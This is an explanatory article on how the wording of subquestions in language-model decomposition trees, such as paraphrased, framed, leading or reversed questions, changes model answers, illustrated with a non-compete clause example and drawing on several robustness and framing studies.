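# How the wording of subquestions changes language-model answers in decomposition trees

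## What is a decomposition tree, and how does wording enter it?

A decomposition tree is a method for answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions and giving each one to a separate worker. The hard question is the root of the tree. One worker, the parent, writes subquestions. Other workers, the children, each answer one subquestion, and the parent combines their answers into an answer to the root question. A child that finds its subquestion too hard can split it again and become a parent itself, which adds a level to the tree. Each point where one worker answers one question is called a node. The workers can be people or language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A child usually sees little beyond the text of its subquestion, so the parent's wording can change the answer.

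For example, a company called Harrow Ltd might want to enforce a non-compete clause against Dana Reid, a sales manager who was made redundant. The clause reads: "For twelve months after the employment ends, for whatever reason, the employee shall not work for a competitor within 20 miles of the Leeds office." The root question is whether Harrow can enforce it. The parent might send one child the question of whether the clause covers people who were made redundant, another the question of what business interest the company is protecting, and a third the question of whether twelve months and 20 miles go further than necessary to protect that interest. Each child answers without access to the other answers, and the parent uses all three to write a conclusion. The discussion below follows the redundancy subquestion because it has a plain answer: "for whatever reason" includes redundancy, so the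 clause applies. The rest of the tree addresses whether a court would enforce it.

### Where the idea comes from

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) imagines a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine, so Hugh can ask a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on. In a comment on the post, Vaniver explained how this regress could help answer a question. Hugh answers the questions he can, divides the others into parts, and builds his answer from the copies' replies. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might ask for three lemmas, and the copy working on the first lemma might ask for smaller ones.

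Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, set out to try this with people, calling the approach factored cognition. In a May 2018 talk, its researchers described "workspaces", each with one question and one user, who could reply, take notes or ask subquestions that went to different users. Only questions and answers passed between workspaces. A short time limit, such as 15 minutes, kept any one person from building a private understanding of the problem. This isolation was meant to make users put their reasoning into text that others could inspect.

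People are slow, though, and trees get large. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the page for the whole project, gives the example of having 100 fast assistants, each with 100 more, which makes 10,000 workers on the second level. Christiano guessed that a tree of ten levels, in which each person asked ten questions and thought for a day, might start without calculus and arrive at general relativity. Such a tree has over a billion nodes. Ought therefore planned from the start to train models to imitate the human workers. In an early test, the research group EleutherAI split up arithmetic tasks that the language model GPT-3 could not otherwise solve and had GPT-3 work through the pieces. By September 2022, Ought was publishing software for writing such trees as language-model programs.

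Oversight researchers, who look for ways to check the work of AI systems, value decomposition partly for its speed and partly because people may be able to check the small steps towards a hard question's answer even when nobody can check the answer itself. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer, a 2022 tutorial, classes decomposition as a method in which people understand how the task is divided and supervise the reasoning steps directly.

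### What isolation does to a question

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran trees of this kind on a model from the generation of Claude 1.3. The model read a question and wrote a list of subquestions, some with placeholders for answers it did not yet have. It answered the subquestions that did not depend on others, filled those answers into the remaining subquestions and revised the list. It repeated these steps until it had enough information, then answered the original question from the collected subquestions and answers. The same model acted as both parent and child, but it answered each subquestion in a fresh context that did not contain the original question, which makes this method factored decomposition.

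The parent's instructions say that the researchers will be "showing someone else the subquestion without showing them the original problem", so each subquestion must include the context needed to answer it. The parent must never write "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that is, and should quote passages in full. A child that lacks the context to answer, as with "What is the dog's name?", may reply "Unknown". Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that, even with these instructions, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that could not be answered without more context, and sometimes repeated them and still got no answer.

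A missing name is a less harmful failure because the child can detect it. If the parent in the contract tree writes "Does it still apply to her?", the child replies "Unknown" and the parent learns that something went wrong. Problems go unnoticed when the child can answer the subquestion but the wording contains more than the parent meant to ask. A junior lawyer who gets an oddly slanted question can ask the partner what they want to know, but an isolated child has only the sentence. It must infer the parent's intent (whether the question is about what the clause covers or what would be fair) and assumptions (such as that English law governs the contract). If the parent already has a guess about the answer, the sentence may reveal that too.

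Isolation keeps the original question's slant away from the child, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected the benefit only "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". The parent writes the subquestions after reading the original question, so they may contain those features.

How much the parent asks in a single question also matters. In *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, Bottman and Richardson (2026) define a "tree of questions" that a model answers from the leaves up to the root, then merge neighbouring questions to see whether the final answer stays the same. Their example asks when World War 2 ended, who was President then, and who that President's wife was. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, correctly answered "Bess Truman" for three of the four ways of splitting or merging the chain. Given the fully merged question, "Who was First Lady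 when World War 2 ended?", it answered "Eleanor Roosevelt". This is one example from one small model, and it changes how the question is split, not just how it is phrased. The two are hard to separate in practice because each merged question needs new wording, and Bottman and Richardson note that this step also depends on a model.

### One subquestion in five wordings

The parent in the contract tree could put the redundancy subquestion in any of the following forms, each with the full clause above it.

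| Form | Text the child receives |
|---|---|
| Neutral open question | How does this clause apply to an employee who lost her job through redundancy? |
| Paraphrase | If redundancy ended an employee's job, what effect does this clause have on her? |
| Framed question | This clause shuts people out of local jobs with competitors for a year. How does it apply to an employee who lost her job through redundancy? |
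| Leading yes/no question | Surely this clause still applies to an employee who lost her job through redundancy? |
| Reversed form | Surely this clause lapses for an employee who lost her job through redundancy? |

A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning and the correct answer and suggests no answer. Researchers have to check that each rewording meets this standard. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then used a model to judge whether each remaining rewording asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a separate classifier to test whether each version implied the other. Human annotators read about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of them, depending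 on the dataset. This procedure is careful, but the meaning may have changed in the remaining few per cent, so some apparent effects of wording could be effects of meaning.

Framing means presenting the same facts or the same choice differently, for example as a gain or as a loss. The framed question in the table contains no made-up facts. A parent that favoured the company could have written an equally truthful question that began with the client relationships the clause protects.

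A leading question is one whose wording suggests which answer is expected. The question in the table is leading even though it suggests the correct answer, because the parent gets back its own guess without an independent check. Leading questions are hard to separate from framing. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, uses "framing" for any phrasing that leans towards a stance. It keeps the facts fixed and puts the slant in the question, in a premise before a neutral question, or in both. Slanted premises matter in a tree because a parent can write a neutral question and still bias it with the background sentence before it.

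Polarity is whether a yes/no question is worded positively or in reverse. Without "surely", the pair in the table becomes "Does this clause apply…?" and "Does this clause lapse…?", which differ in polarity but don't suggest an answer. A child that answers from the clause says yes to one and no to the other, so anyone comparing the two must first recode the reversed answers. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), researchers asked open models whether an action was wise and, separately, whether it was unwise or a mistake. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-24B were consistent, answering yes to "wise" 19–36% of the time and to the reversed wordings 75–90% of the time. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B mostly answered no either way, which, after recoding, means rejecting an action under one wording and favouring it under the other.

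Reversing a question with "not" can cause a different problem, because a yes becomes ambiguous. It can affirm the term the question names or confirm the negative statement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares five wordings of the same item: a neutral choice, a yes/no question, "do you agree", "don't you agree" and a request to disagree. It acknowledges that the "don't you agree" version is ambiguous. How models use yes also varies by language. For questions with a negated evaluative adjective, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports that the average share of yes answers affirming the named term was 0.97 in English and 0.21 in Chinese. The table therefore uses "lapses" instead of the more obvious "does not apply".

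### Counting changed answers

Suppose the parent has five yes/no subquestions about what the clause contains. A researcher puts each one to the same model three times, twice in its original wording and then once in a paraphrase. The answers below are invented.

| Subquestion | Correct | Parent's wording | Same wording again | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clause apply after redundancy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
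| Does it name an area? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it last longer than six months? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it forbid all contact with old clients? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does it cover work for a competitor? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when only the wording changes. Two of the five answers, those about redundancy and old clients, change between the parent's wording and the paraphrase, so the flip rate is 40%. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording tested, which is three of five, or 60%. Ordinary accuracy is 80% under either wording, so a researcher who compared only those two figures would see no effect from rewording.

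Studies define flip rates differently. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer yes/no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, so more paraphrases per question mean more chances to flip. However, a pairwise count on 500 of the questions correlated closely with this measure (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order. Faghih and colleagues define "prediction flip rate" more narrowly. Among the questions a model answered correctly in the original wording, they measure how often its majority answer across all wordings is wrong. For factual questions, they also sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a switch from one wrong answer to another is not counted, even though it changes the answer that a parent question has to build on.

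The noise floor is how often the answers change when the same wording is asked again. In the table it is 20%, because one of the five answers, the one about old clients, changed before any rewording. Half of the 40% flip rate may therefore have nothing to do with the paraphrase. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term "prediction noise" for the different answers that one model gives to one question, but it also counts prompt formatting as a source of that noise, so the term does not clearly separate the noise floor from the effect of changing the prompt.

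The noise floor, meaning how much a model's answers vary between identical runs, is not negligible. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of sixteen invented patient cases without changing anything, and its decisions differed in 8.7% of the paired comparisons. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero removed the variation in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own machines, but not in a model hosted by an outside provider. So the deterministic settings that Faghih and colleagues relied on may not have removed all the noise from the hosted GPT models they tested. The newest models vary too. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a counting test on images, the standard deviation of a model's score between repeats ranged from 0.19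 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another.

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate does not give the size of the wording effect. Suppose a model answers "applies" with probability 0.9 under the parent's wording and 0.7 under the paraphrase. Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "applies", so the floors are 0.18 and 0.42, or 0.30 on average. One run of each wording disagrees with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that, for any two-way answer, the expected flip rate is the average of the two floors plus the square of the difference in probability. A 20-point drop would matter to anyone relying on the tree, but it adds only 4 points to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the floor is therefore weak evidence that wording is harmless. Measuring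 how far the wording moved the answer to a particular subquestion requires repeated runs under both wordings.

How much answers vary when a question is repeated unchanged may itself depend on how the parent writes it. The least stable of the medical agent's six decisions, at 17.9%, was whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, the one decision for which the researchers had given no criteria. The figure for escalating to intensive care was 2.2%. Comparing six different decisions doesn't test the effect of wording, but it suggests that a parent who asks whether a clause is "reasonable" without naming a standard should expect answers to vary even when the question stays the same.

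## How often does a neutral rewording change a model's answer?

A neutral rewording usually changes a model's average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but it changes a much larger share of the individual answers. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased questions for 13 models, more than a fifth of some models' answers changed, but many of the changes cancelled out in the average. They asked each question on its own, outside any decomposition tree, and the newest models they tested date from April 2025.

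### Thirteen models, four sets of questions

Four of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two were Llama models from Meta and seven were Qwen models from Alibaba. Six of the Qwen models belong to the Qwen 3 family and range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

Two of the four datasets test factual knowledge. SimpleQA consists of short questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. The other two are GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. The models wrote their own answers instead of picking from a list. Some rewordings changed the structure of the question, for example by reordering clauses or swapping in synonyms, and others changed its tone, for example from neutral to casual or polite. GSM8K questions had an average of about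 eight rewordings.

Faghih and colleagues counted changed answers in two ways. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result under the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings. A result is correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted. A looser count includes every question where any two wordings led to different results. GPT-4.1 scored as follows.

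| Dataset | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Among models that answered without first reasoning at length, Qwen 3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer had the highest mismatch rate (23%) and the highest share of questions with conflicting results (47%). Larger models were generally more consistent. On GSM8K, for example, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 4.1% for the largest. On SimpleQA without long reasoning, however, the smallest model had a lower rate than the largest, 9.1% against 15.0%, probably because it declined to answer 90% of the questions in their original wording,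 and declining both wordings counts as consistent. Long reasoning also improved consistency on average, but it raised the smallest model's mismatch rate on SimpleQA to 28.4%.

The gap between facts and maths suggests that rewording may do more damage to subquestions that depend on recall. A child asked to name the President at the end of World War 2 must recall a fact, as in SimpleQA, whereas one given the full text of a non-compete clause has the information it needs, as it would with a maths problem. This is only a guess, because none of the four datasets tests questions about a quoted document.

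### Flips that cancel out

Average accuracy stays the same when a model loses as many correct answers as it gains. This happened with Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. The table below converts the percentages that Faghih and colleagues report into numbers of questions.

| | Correct under most wordings | Not correct under most wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the original wording | 43 | 22 | 65 |
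| Not correct in the original wording | 22 | 298 | 320 |
| Total | 65 | 320 | 385 |

Accuracy is 16.9% with either wording, but 44 of the 385 questions (11%) changed between correct and not correct. The mismatch rate for this model and dataset is 23.1%, or 89 questions, because it also counts the 45 questions that moved between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23% of questions "receive different correctness labels", but some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. On MATH-500, the researchers graded answers only as right or wrong, so the 23.3% for Qwen 3 0.6B does measure changes in correctness. On SimpleQA, the same model's labels differed on 21.8% of questions, but it was right only about 1% of the time, so nearly all of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

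The distinction matters in a tree because, as with a missing name, a parent can notice an "Unknown" but not a wrong answer.

Strict accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording, shows how much of the model's score depends on phrasing. GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on TruthfulQA with the original wording alone, but its strict accuracy was 58.5%. On SimpleQA, the figures were 38.3% and 25.0%. Adding wordings can lower strict accuracy but never raise it, so these results depend on how many wordings the researchers tried. The maths figures are less reliable because the paper gives GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another.

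Some of the measured effect may come from rewordings that changed the question. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, while the accuracy of their most common answers changed much less. One or two faulty rewordings in an otherwise sound set would produce this pattern. GSM8K also had the lowest agreement of the four datasets in the human check, at 92.4%, so people disputed about one rewording in thirteen.

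Faghih and colleagues tested this possibility by keeping only the GSM8K rewordings that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 judged equivalent to the original. Mismatch rates barely changed for weaker models. Llama 3 8B's rate, for example, fell from 13.7% to 13.1%. The rates for the OpenAI models from GPT-4o onwards fell by between a quarter and a half, with GPT-4.1's falling from 3.1% to 2.0%. The researchers conclude that their findings hold under the stricter filter, and the overall pattern does. But for a strong model on maths, changes in meaning may have caused a sizeable part of an already small effect. The stricter filter also left fewer rewordings per question, which could account for some of the fall.

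The study does not report how often answers changed when the researchers repeated the original wording, so there is no baseline for random variation to compare these rates with.

### Typos cost more than paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), by a different group mostly at Meta, tested newer models on a wider range of changes. It altered the prompts in six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, added text and paraphrases. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open Llama and Qwen models, again tested on single questions.

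Their main tool is a formula that divides the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not. Let D stand for the question and P for the version of the prompt. Then:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P(Y | D)) + E_D(Var_P(Y | D))

The first term measures how much average accuracy differs from question to question, which reflects difficulty. The second measures how much the results vary between versions of the same question, averaged over all questions. Suppose a model answers two questions under four wordings each, and gets the first right every time and the second right twice. Its average accuracies on the two questions are 1 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.0625. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, for an average of 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and two-thirds of it comes from wording.

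Romanou and colleagues call this share brittleness. It was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Brittleness differs from a flip rate. A model that answered every question correctly under nine versions out of ten would have a brittleness of 100%, because no question would be harder than any other. Brittleness would be zero if a model always got the same half of the questions right, whatever the version, even though that model would be far less accurate. The share also depends on which changes the researchers include, since harsher ones raise it.

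Another weakness of the formula, which the paper acknowledges, comes from running each version of a prompt only once. The researchers could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between identical runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, however it is phrased. With one run per wording, some answers will be right and others wrong, and the formula will count their variance, about 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), as an effect of wording. The full formula has a third term for differences between identical runs, but Romanou and colleagues assume it is close to zero, so they describe the wording term as an upper bound.

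The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy are lost with the worst change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. "Padding" means spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at the start and end of the prompt, and "added text" includes personas and emotional appeals.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
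|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to paraphrasing, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have put the questions into more standard language that is easier for other models. If the second explanation is right, these figures understate the harm that paraphrases written by people would do.

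The word-level changes were severe. GPT-5's loss of 9.32 points came from typos, with each word having a 50% chance of containing one. Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss came from extra spaces, which the software inserted after about one character in ten, in runs of up to ten spaces. It lost 4.28 points from typos. A parent model is unlikely to write subquestions like these, so the paraphrase column is more relevant to a decomposition tree.

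In that column, the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.38) and GPT-5 (5.66) is less certain than it looks. When the researchers recalculated the averages with different samples of the six benchmarks, the 95% interval was 0 to 1.49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.69 to 12.35 for GPT-5. The intervals overlap, and the width of GPT-5's suggests that its loss varied a lot between benchmarks. The researchers also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which people often choose to save money but which does not show the model at its best.

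Many answers can change while accuracy barely moves, because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. This could be true of both Claude Opus 4.5, whose average accuracy fell by 0.38 points, and the small Qwen model, whose average stayed at 16.9%. The brittleness score reflects flips in both directions, but it pools paraphrase with every other kind of change, so it gives no separate figure for it.

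### Could the scoring be at fault?

Early studies reported much larger effects. In 2023 Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that changing only the formatting, such as capitalisation, spacing or separators, could shift accuracy by up to 76 points, according to Faghih and colleagues.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method for multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, ignoring any written answer. Another searches the model's text for an expected string. Either method can mark a correct answer wrong when a new instruction changes how the model expresses it.

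Hua and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the instructions around each question, with different phrasing and answer formats. They ran seven models on six benchmarks and compared the usual scoring with a second model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. Under the usual scoring, Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the instructions. The standard deviation was 28 points under the usual scoring and half a point with a model as judge. On a maths benchmark where the scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, results were stable under both methods.

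This is strong evidence that poor scoring produced many of the large swings in average accuracy, but weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. In the paper's human check, people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. The grade was the same every time for 73% of the questions. The other 27% went from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one version, though Hua and colleagues present the result as a sign of stability. For Gemma 2 on the science questions, the grade changed for 14% of the questions, but average accuracy hardly moved because the flips again cancelled out.

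Both studies ran GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, so their results there can be compared directly. Hua and colleagues found that varying the instructions changed whether the model was correct on 12% of the questions. Faghih and colleagues varied the question instead, and their results imply a figure of 14%, since the model answered 22.5% of questions correctly under at least one wording and 8.4% under every wording. The 12% figure is based on only 50 questions, so the close match may be luck.

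The objection does little to weaken the results of Faghih and colleagues, who had already taken most of the precautions that would address it. Four models graded each factual answer, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed, including both of the OpenAI models on the panel. For maths, software converted equivalent numbers to the same form before comparing them. Graders can still make mistakes, but a mistake would look like a wording effect only if it depended on how the question was worded.

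Romanou and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to scoring errors. Their software read each multiple-choice answer from a special tag that the model had to write, so a correct answer outside the tag would have counted as wrong. GPT-5's results give some reason to suspect that this happened. Its score fell 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, not much less than the 4.6 points it fell when GPT-4o paraphrased the question freely. Most other changes lowered its score by 3.5 to 6 points, except padding, which had almost no effect, and typos and missing words, which lowered it more. Losses this similar may share a cause unrelated to meaning, possibly missing tags, but the published results are not enough to tell.

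The scoring problem is clearer in a smaller test on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their solutions. Qwen 3 32B scored 65% on the unaltered questions, whereas Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for the same model on a sample from the same dataset. The 29-point gap suggests that the standard scoring missed many correct answers. Padding lowered the model's score to 20%. Some of that fall may be real, but finding out how much would require regrading the answers.

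Scoring errors can also occur inside a tree. If a program passes answers from child to parent by looking for a particular format, it loses correct answers in the wrong format, just as a benchmark's scorer would. A parent model that reads the child's whole reply avoids this problem, but rewording can still change whether the child's answer is correct, as human graders found on 27% of questions.

### Why would a model depend on phrasing?

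Researchers have proposed two main explanations, and the evidence for both is thin.

One explanation is that a model does better with phrasings that were common in its training text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested how rewording changed a 1-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice answers to easy science questions. In English, 102 answers went from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In Spanish, the counts were 126 and 124. According to the paper, several correct English answers had benefited from short, common wording, such as "mutualism", and lost that advantage after rewording. The Spanish options were translations that were already longer and less idiomatic, so rewording helped about as often as it hurt.

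This fits the numbers, but the test chose answers by comparing the options' probabilities, a method that Hua and colleagues criticise. Under that method, a common phrase has an advantage because the model assigns it a higher probability whether or not it is correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about a child that writes its own answer. The same idea appears in *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewording test prompts. It includes changes between formal and informal language on the ground that the two come from different parts of the training data, which is a reason to test such changes but not evidence that they affect answers.

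The second explanation is that a model may have learned a fact but retrieve it only when the question is similar enough to the text it learned the fact from. Faghih and colleagues suggest that two equivalent questions can lead to different internal representations, and so to different answers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues made the related claim, in the title of a 2025 paper, that "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance".

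The best support for this view comes from questions that a model gets wrong at first and right after rewording. GPT-4.1 missed 62% of the SimpleQA questions in their original wording, but answered a fifth of those correctly under at least one other wording. Faghih and colleagues argue that the model must have had the knowledge, because it is unlikely to guess a specific name or date by chance. This argument is reasonable for SimpleQA but less convincing for TruthfulQA, where GPT-4.1 corrected 45% of its misses, since a question about a common misconception may have only two or three plausible answers. Even on SimpleQA, a model that alternates between two names might have given the correct one if the researchers had repeated the original question, so repeated runs are needed to tell whether the new wording helped or the extra attempts did.

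Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation of the benchmarks cannot fully explain why rewording changes models' answers. If models had memorised the original questions, rewording would make their answers worse, and average accuracy on GSM8K did fall for every model. But memorisation would not explain why so many wrong answers became right.

If common phrasing is what helps, a parent model that writes plain, conventional questions should do well with most children. If retrieval instead depends on how closely a question resembles the text a particular child learned from, no single style of phrasing will be best for every question, and a parent has no obvious way to find the right one in advance.

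### Results from 2026

Most of the figures so far come from models that developers have since replaced. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), a study of how models make decisions, provides a more recent result. To check its main findings, the study paraphrased 262 prompts and ran each version four times. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, vetted the paraphrases separately, and the study excluded any paraphrase that either model rejected. Across the four models tested, it found no statistically reliable shift in how often they made the choice it was tracking.

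The repeated runs improve on the single runs of Romanou and colleagues. However, the study measured choices rather than correct answers, and it looked for a shift in the average. The average would not have changed if paraphrasing had pushed some prompts one way and an equal number the other way.

Neutral rewording can also have a small effect compared with other changes to a prompt. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes. They asked each question either on its own or as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They compared the effects of task and paraphrase on Llama 3.3 70B, and the task changed the model's choices far more. Most of the choices were matters of preference, such as which country has "better vibes". Country rankings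 on matters of fact, such as life expectancy, changed less.

A parent that rewrites the redundancy subquestion may therefore change the answer more by adding what the answer is for than by choosing different words. For example, adding "for a letter to her solicitor" to the end of "How does this clause apply to an employee who lost her job through redundancy?" keeps the question about the same clause but tells the child what kind of document to imagine writing.

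## What do framed and leading questions do that neutral rewordings do not?

Framed and leading questions push a model's answers in one direction, whereas neutral rewordings change them in no consistent direction. Many of the changes from neutral rewordings cancel out in the model's average accuracy, but the effects of a leading question don't. If a parent words every subquestion to fit one guess, the children's answers may agree with each other and all be wrong.

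The evidence comes from single questions and short conversations, not from working decomposition trees. Many of the models tested are small open models, though some studies also include commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini.

### Naming an option in the question

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) collected 756 situations from law, finance, medicine and household robotics and wrote 54,756 questions about them. Specialists in each field set the correct answer and the wrong options. A language model then drafted slanted wordings, which the specialists accepted or rejected. Nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters answered the questions on law, finance and medicine.

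In one legal example, a person with a small claim against a national chain asks whom to file it against. The correct category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The bias can enter in three places.

| Where the bias enters | Example that points to the wrong category |
|---|---|
| The question | Is this a consumer question? |
| A premise attached to a neutral question | Which category is this, based on the user's dissatisfaction with a shop? |
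| Both | Given the user's dissatisfaction with a shop, is this a consumer question? |

In the multiple-choice version, the model always picks one of four options, whatever the question suggests. Accuracy was 55–62% on neutral questions, 70–90% when the bias pointed to the correct option, and 48–62% when it pointed to a wrong one. These ranges average over the three places, which obscures how much the question alone can change accuracy. The next table shows accuracy when the question named an option and had no premise.

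| Model | Question names the correct option | Question names a wrong option | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.5% | 41.3% | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 79.7% | 44.0% | 35.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
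| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 |

The smallest models have some of the best scores in the first column, where the question names the correct option, because they tend to agree with whichever option is named. Llama 3.1 70B scores 17 points lower than Llama 3.1 8B in that column, but 27 points higher when the question names a wrong option. The gap between naming the correct option and naming a wrong one shrinks with model size in every family, so these results probably overstate the effect on today's largest models, which the study did not test.

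The same data allow a rough comparison between rewording a slanted question and changing the option it names. Kim and colleagues asked each question in three ways, such as "Is this A?" and "This is A, right?". Requiring a correct answer under all three lowered scores by 3 to 9 points, while scores differed by 6 to 60 points depending on whether the question named the correct option or a wrong one. The two effects were similar in size for Llama 3.1 70B, but for the small models the option named mattered far more than the phrasing.

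### Is a slanted premise less harmful?

Kim and colleagues conclude that a slanted question does more harm than a slanted premise attached to a neutral question. Models scored 27.5–61.0% on questions that named a wrong option and 67–85% on neutral questions with a misleading premise.

The second range is suspiciously high, because the same models scored only 55–62% on neutral questions with no premise, and a misleading premise should not help. The paper's question templates may explain this. The template for this condition reads "Is this A based on…", where A is the correct option and the premise points to a wrong one. If the multiple-choice questions followed this template, they named the correct answer, which alone could have raised the scores. The two ranges would then compare questions that name a wrong option with questions that name the right one.

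The robotics test is inconclusive. GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot and completed 5 points more of its task when the slant in the instruction suited the task than when it did not. For slanted premises, the difference was 1 point. But the example instructions differ very little. The slanted instruction begins "For decoration" and the slanted premise begins "To decorate the living room", so it is hard to see why one counts as a question and the other as a premise.

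A cleaner comparison uses only questions that named a wrong option, with and without a misleading premise before them. Adding the premise raised accuracy slightly in eight of the nine models and lowered it by 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B. A misleading premise therefore seems to do little extra harm when the question already names a wrong answer. It remains unclear how much harm the premise does before a neutral question, as when a parent writes a careful question after a one-sided background sentence.

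### Why every model scored zero on yes/no questions

Strict accuracy, which requires a model to answer every yes/no question about a situation correctly, was 0% for all nine models in the paper. This measure is very demanding, so the score does not necessarily mean the models failed completely.

Each situation has at least 54 yes/no questions and about 63 on average. If a model answered each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 54 right in only 6% of situations (0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06). Kim and colleagues show that real errors cluster in particular situations, so such a model would do somewhat better than 6%. The tested models were far less accurate, averaging 52–61%. A model that always answered yes would score exactly 50%, because yes is the correct answer to half of the questions.

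Some of the questions are also hard to answer clearly. Half are negated, and many of these take a form such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", which is ambiguous, like other yes/no questions that contain "not". Kim and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so the human pass rate is unknown.

Other expected answers are debatable. One question is whether the example is a courts question, based on the user's dissatisfaction with a shop that closed. The benchmark's expected answer is no, presumably because the dissatisfaction is a poor reason for the classification. A model that answers yes is marked wrong even though it has the category right.

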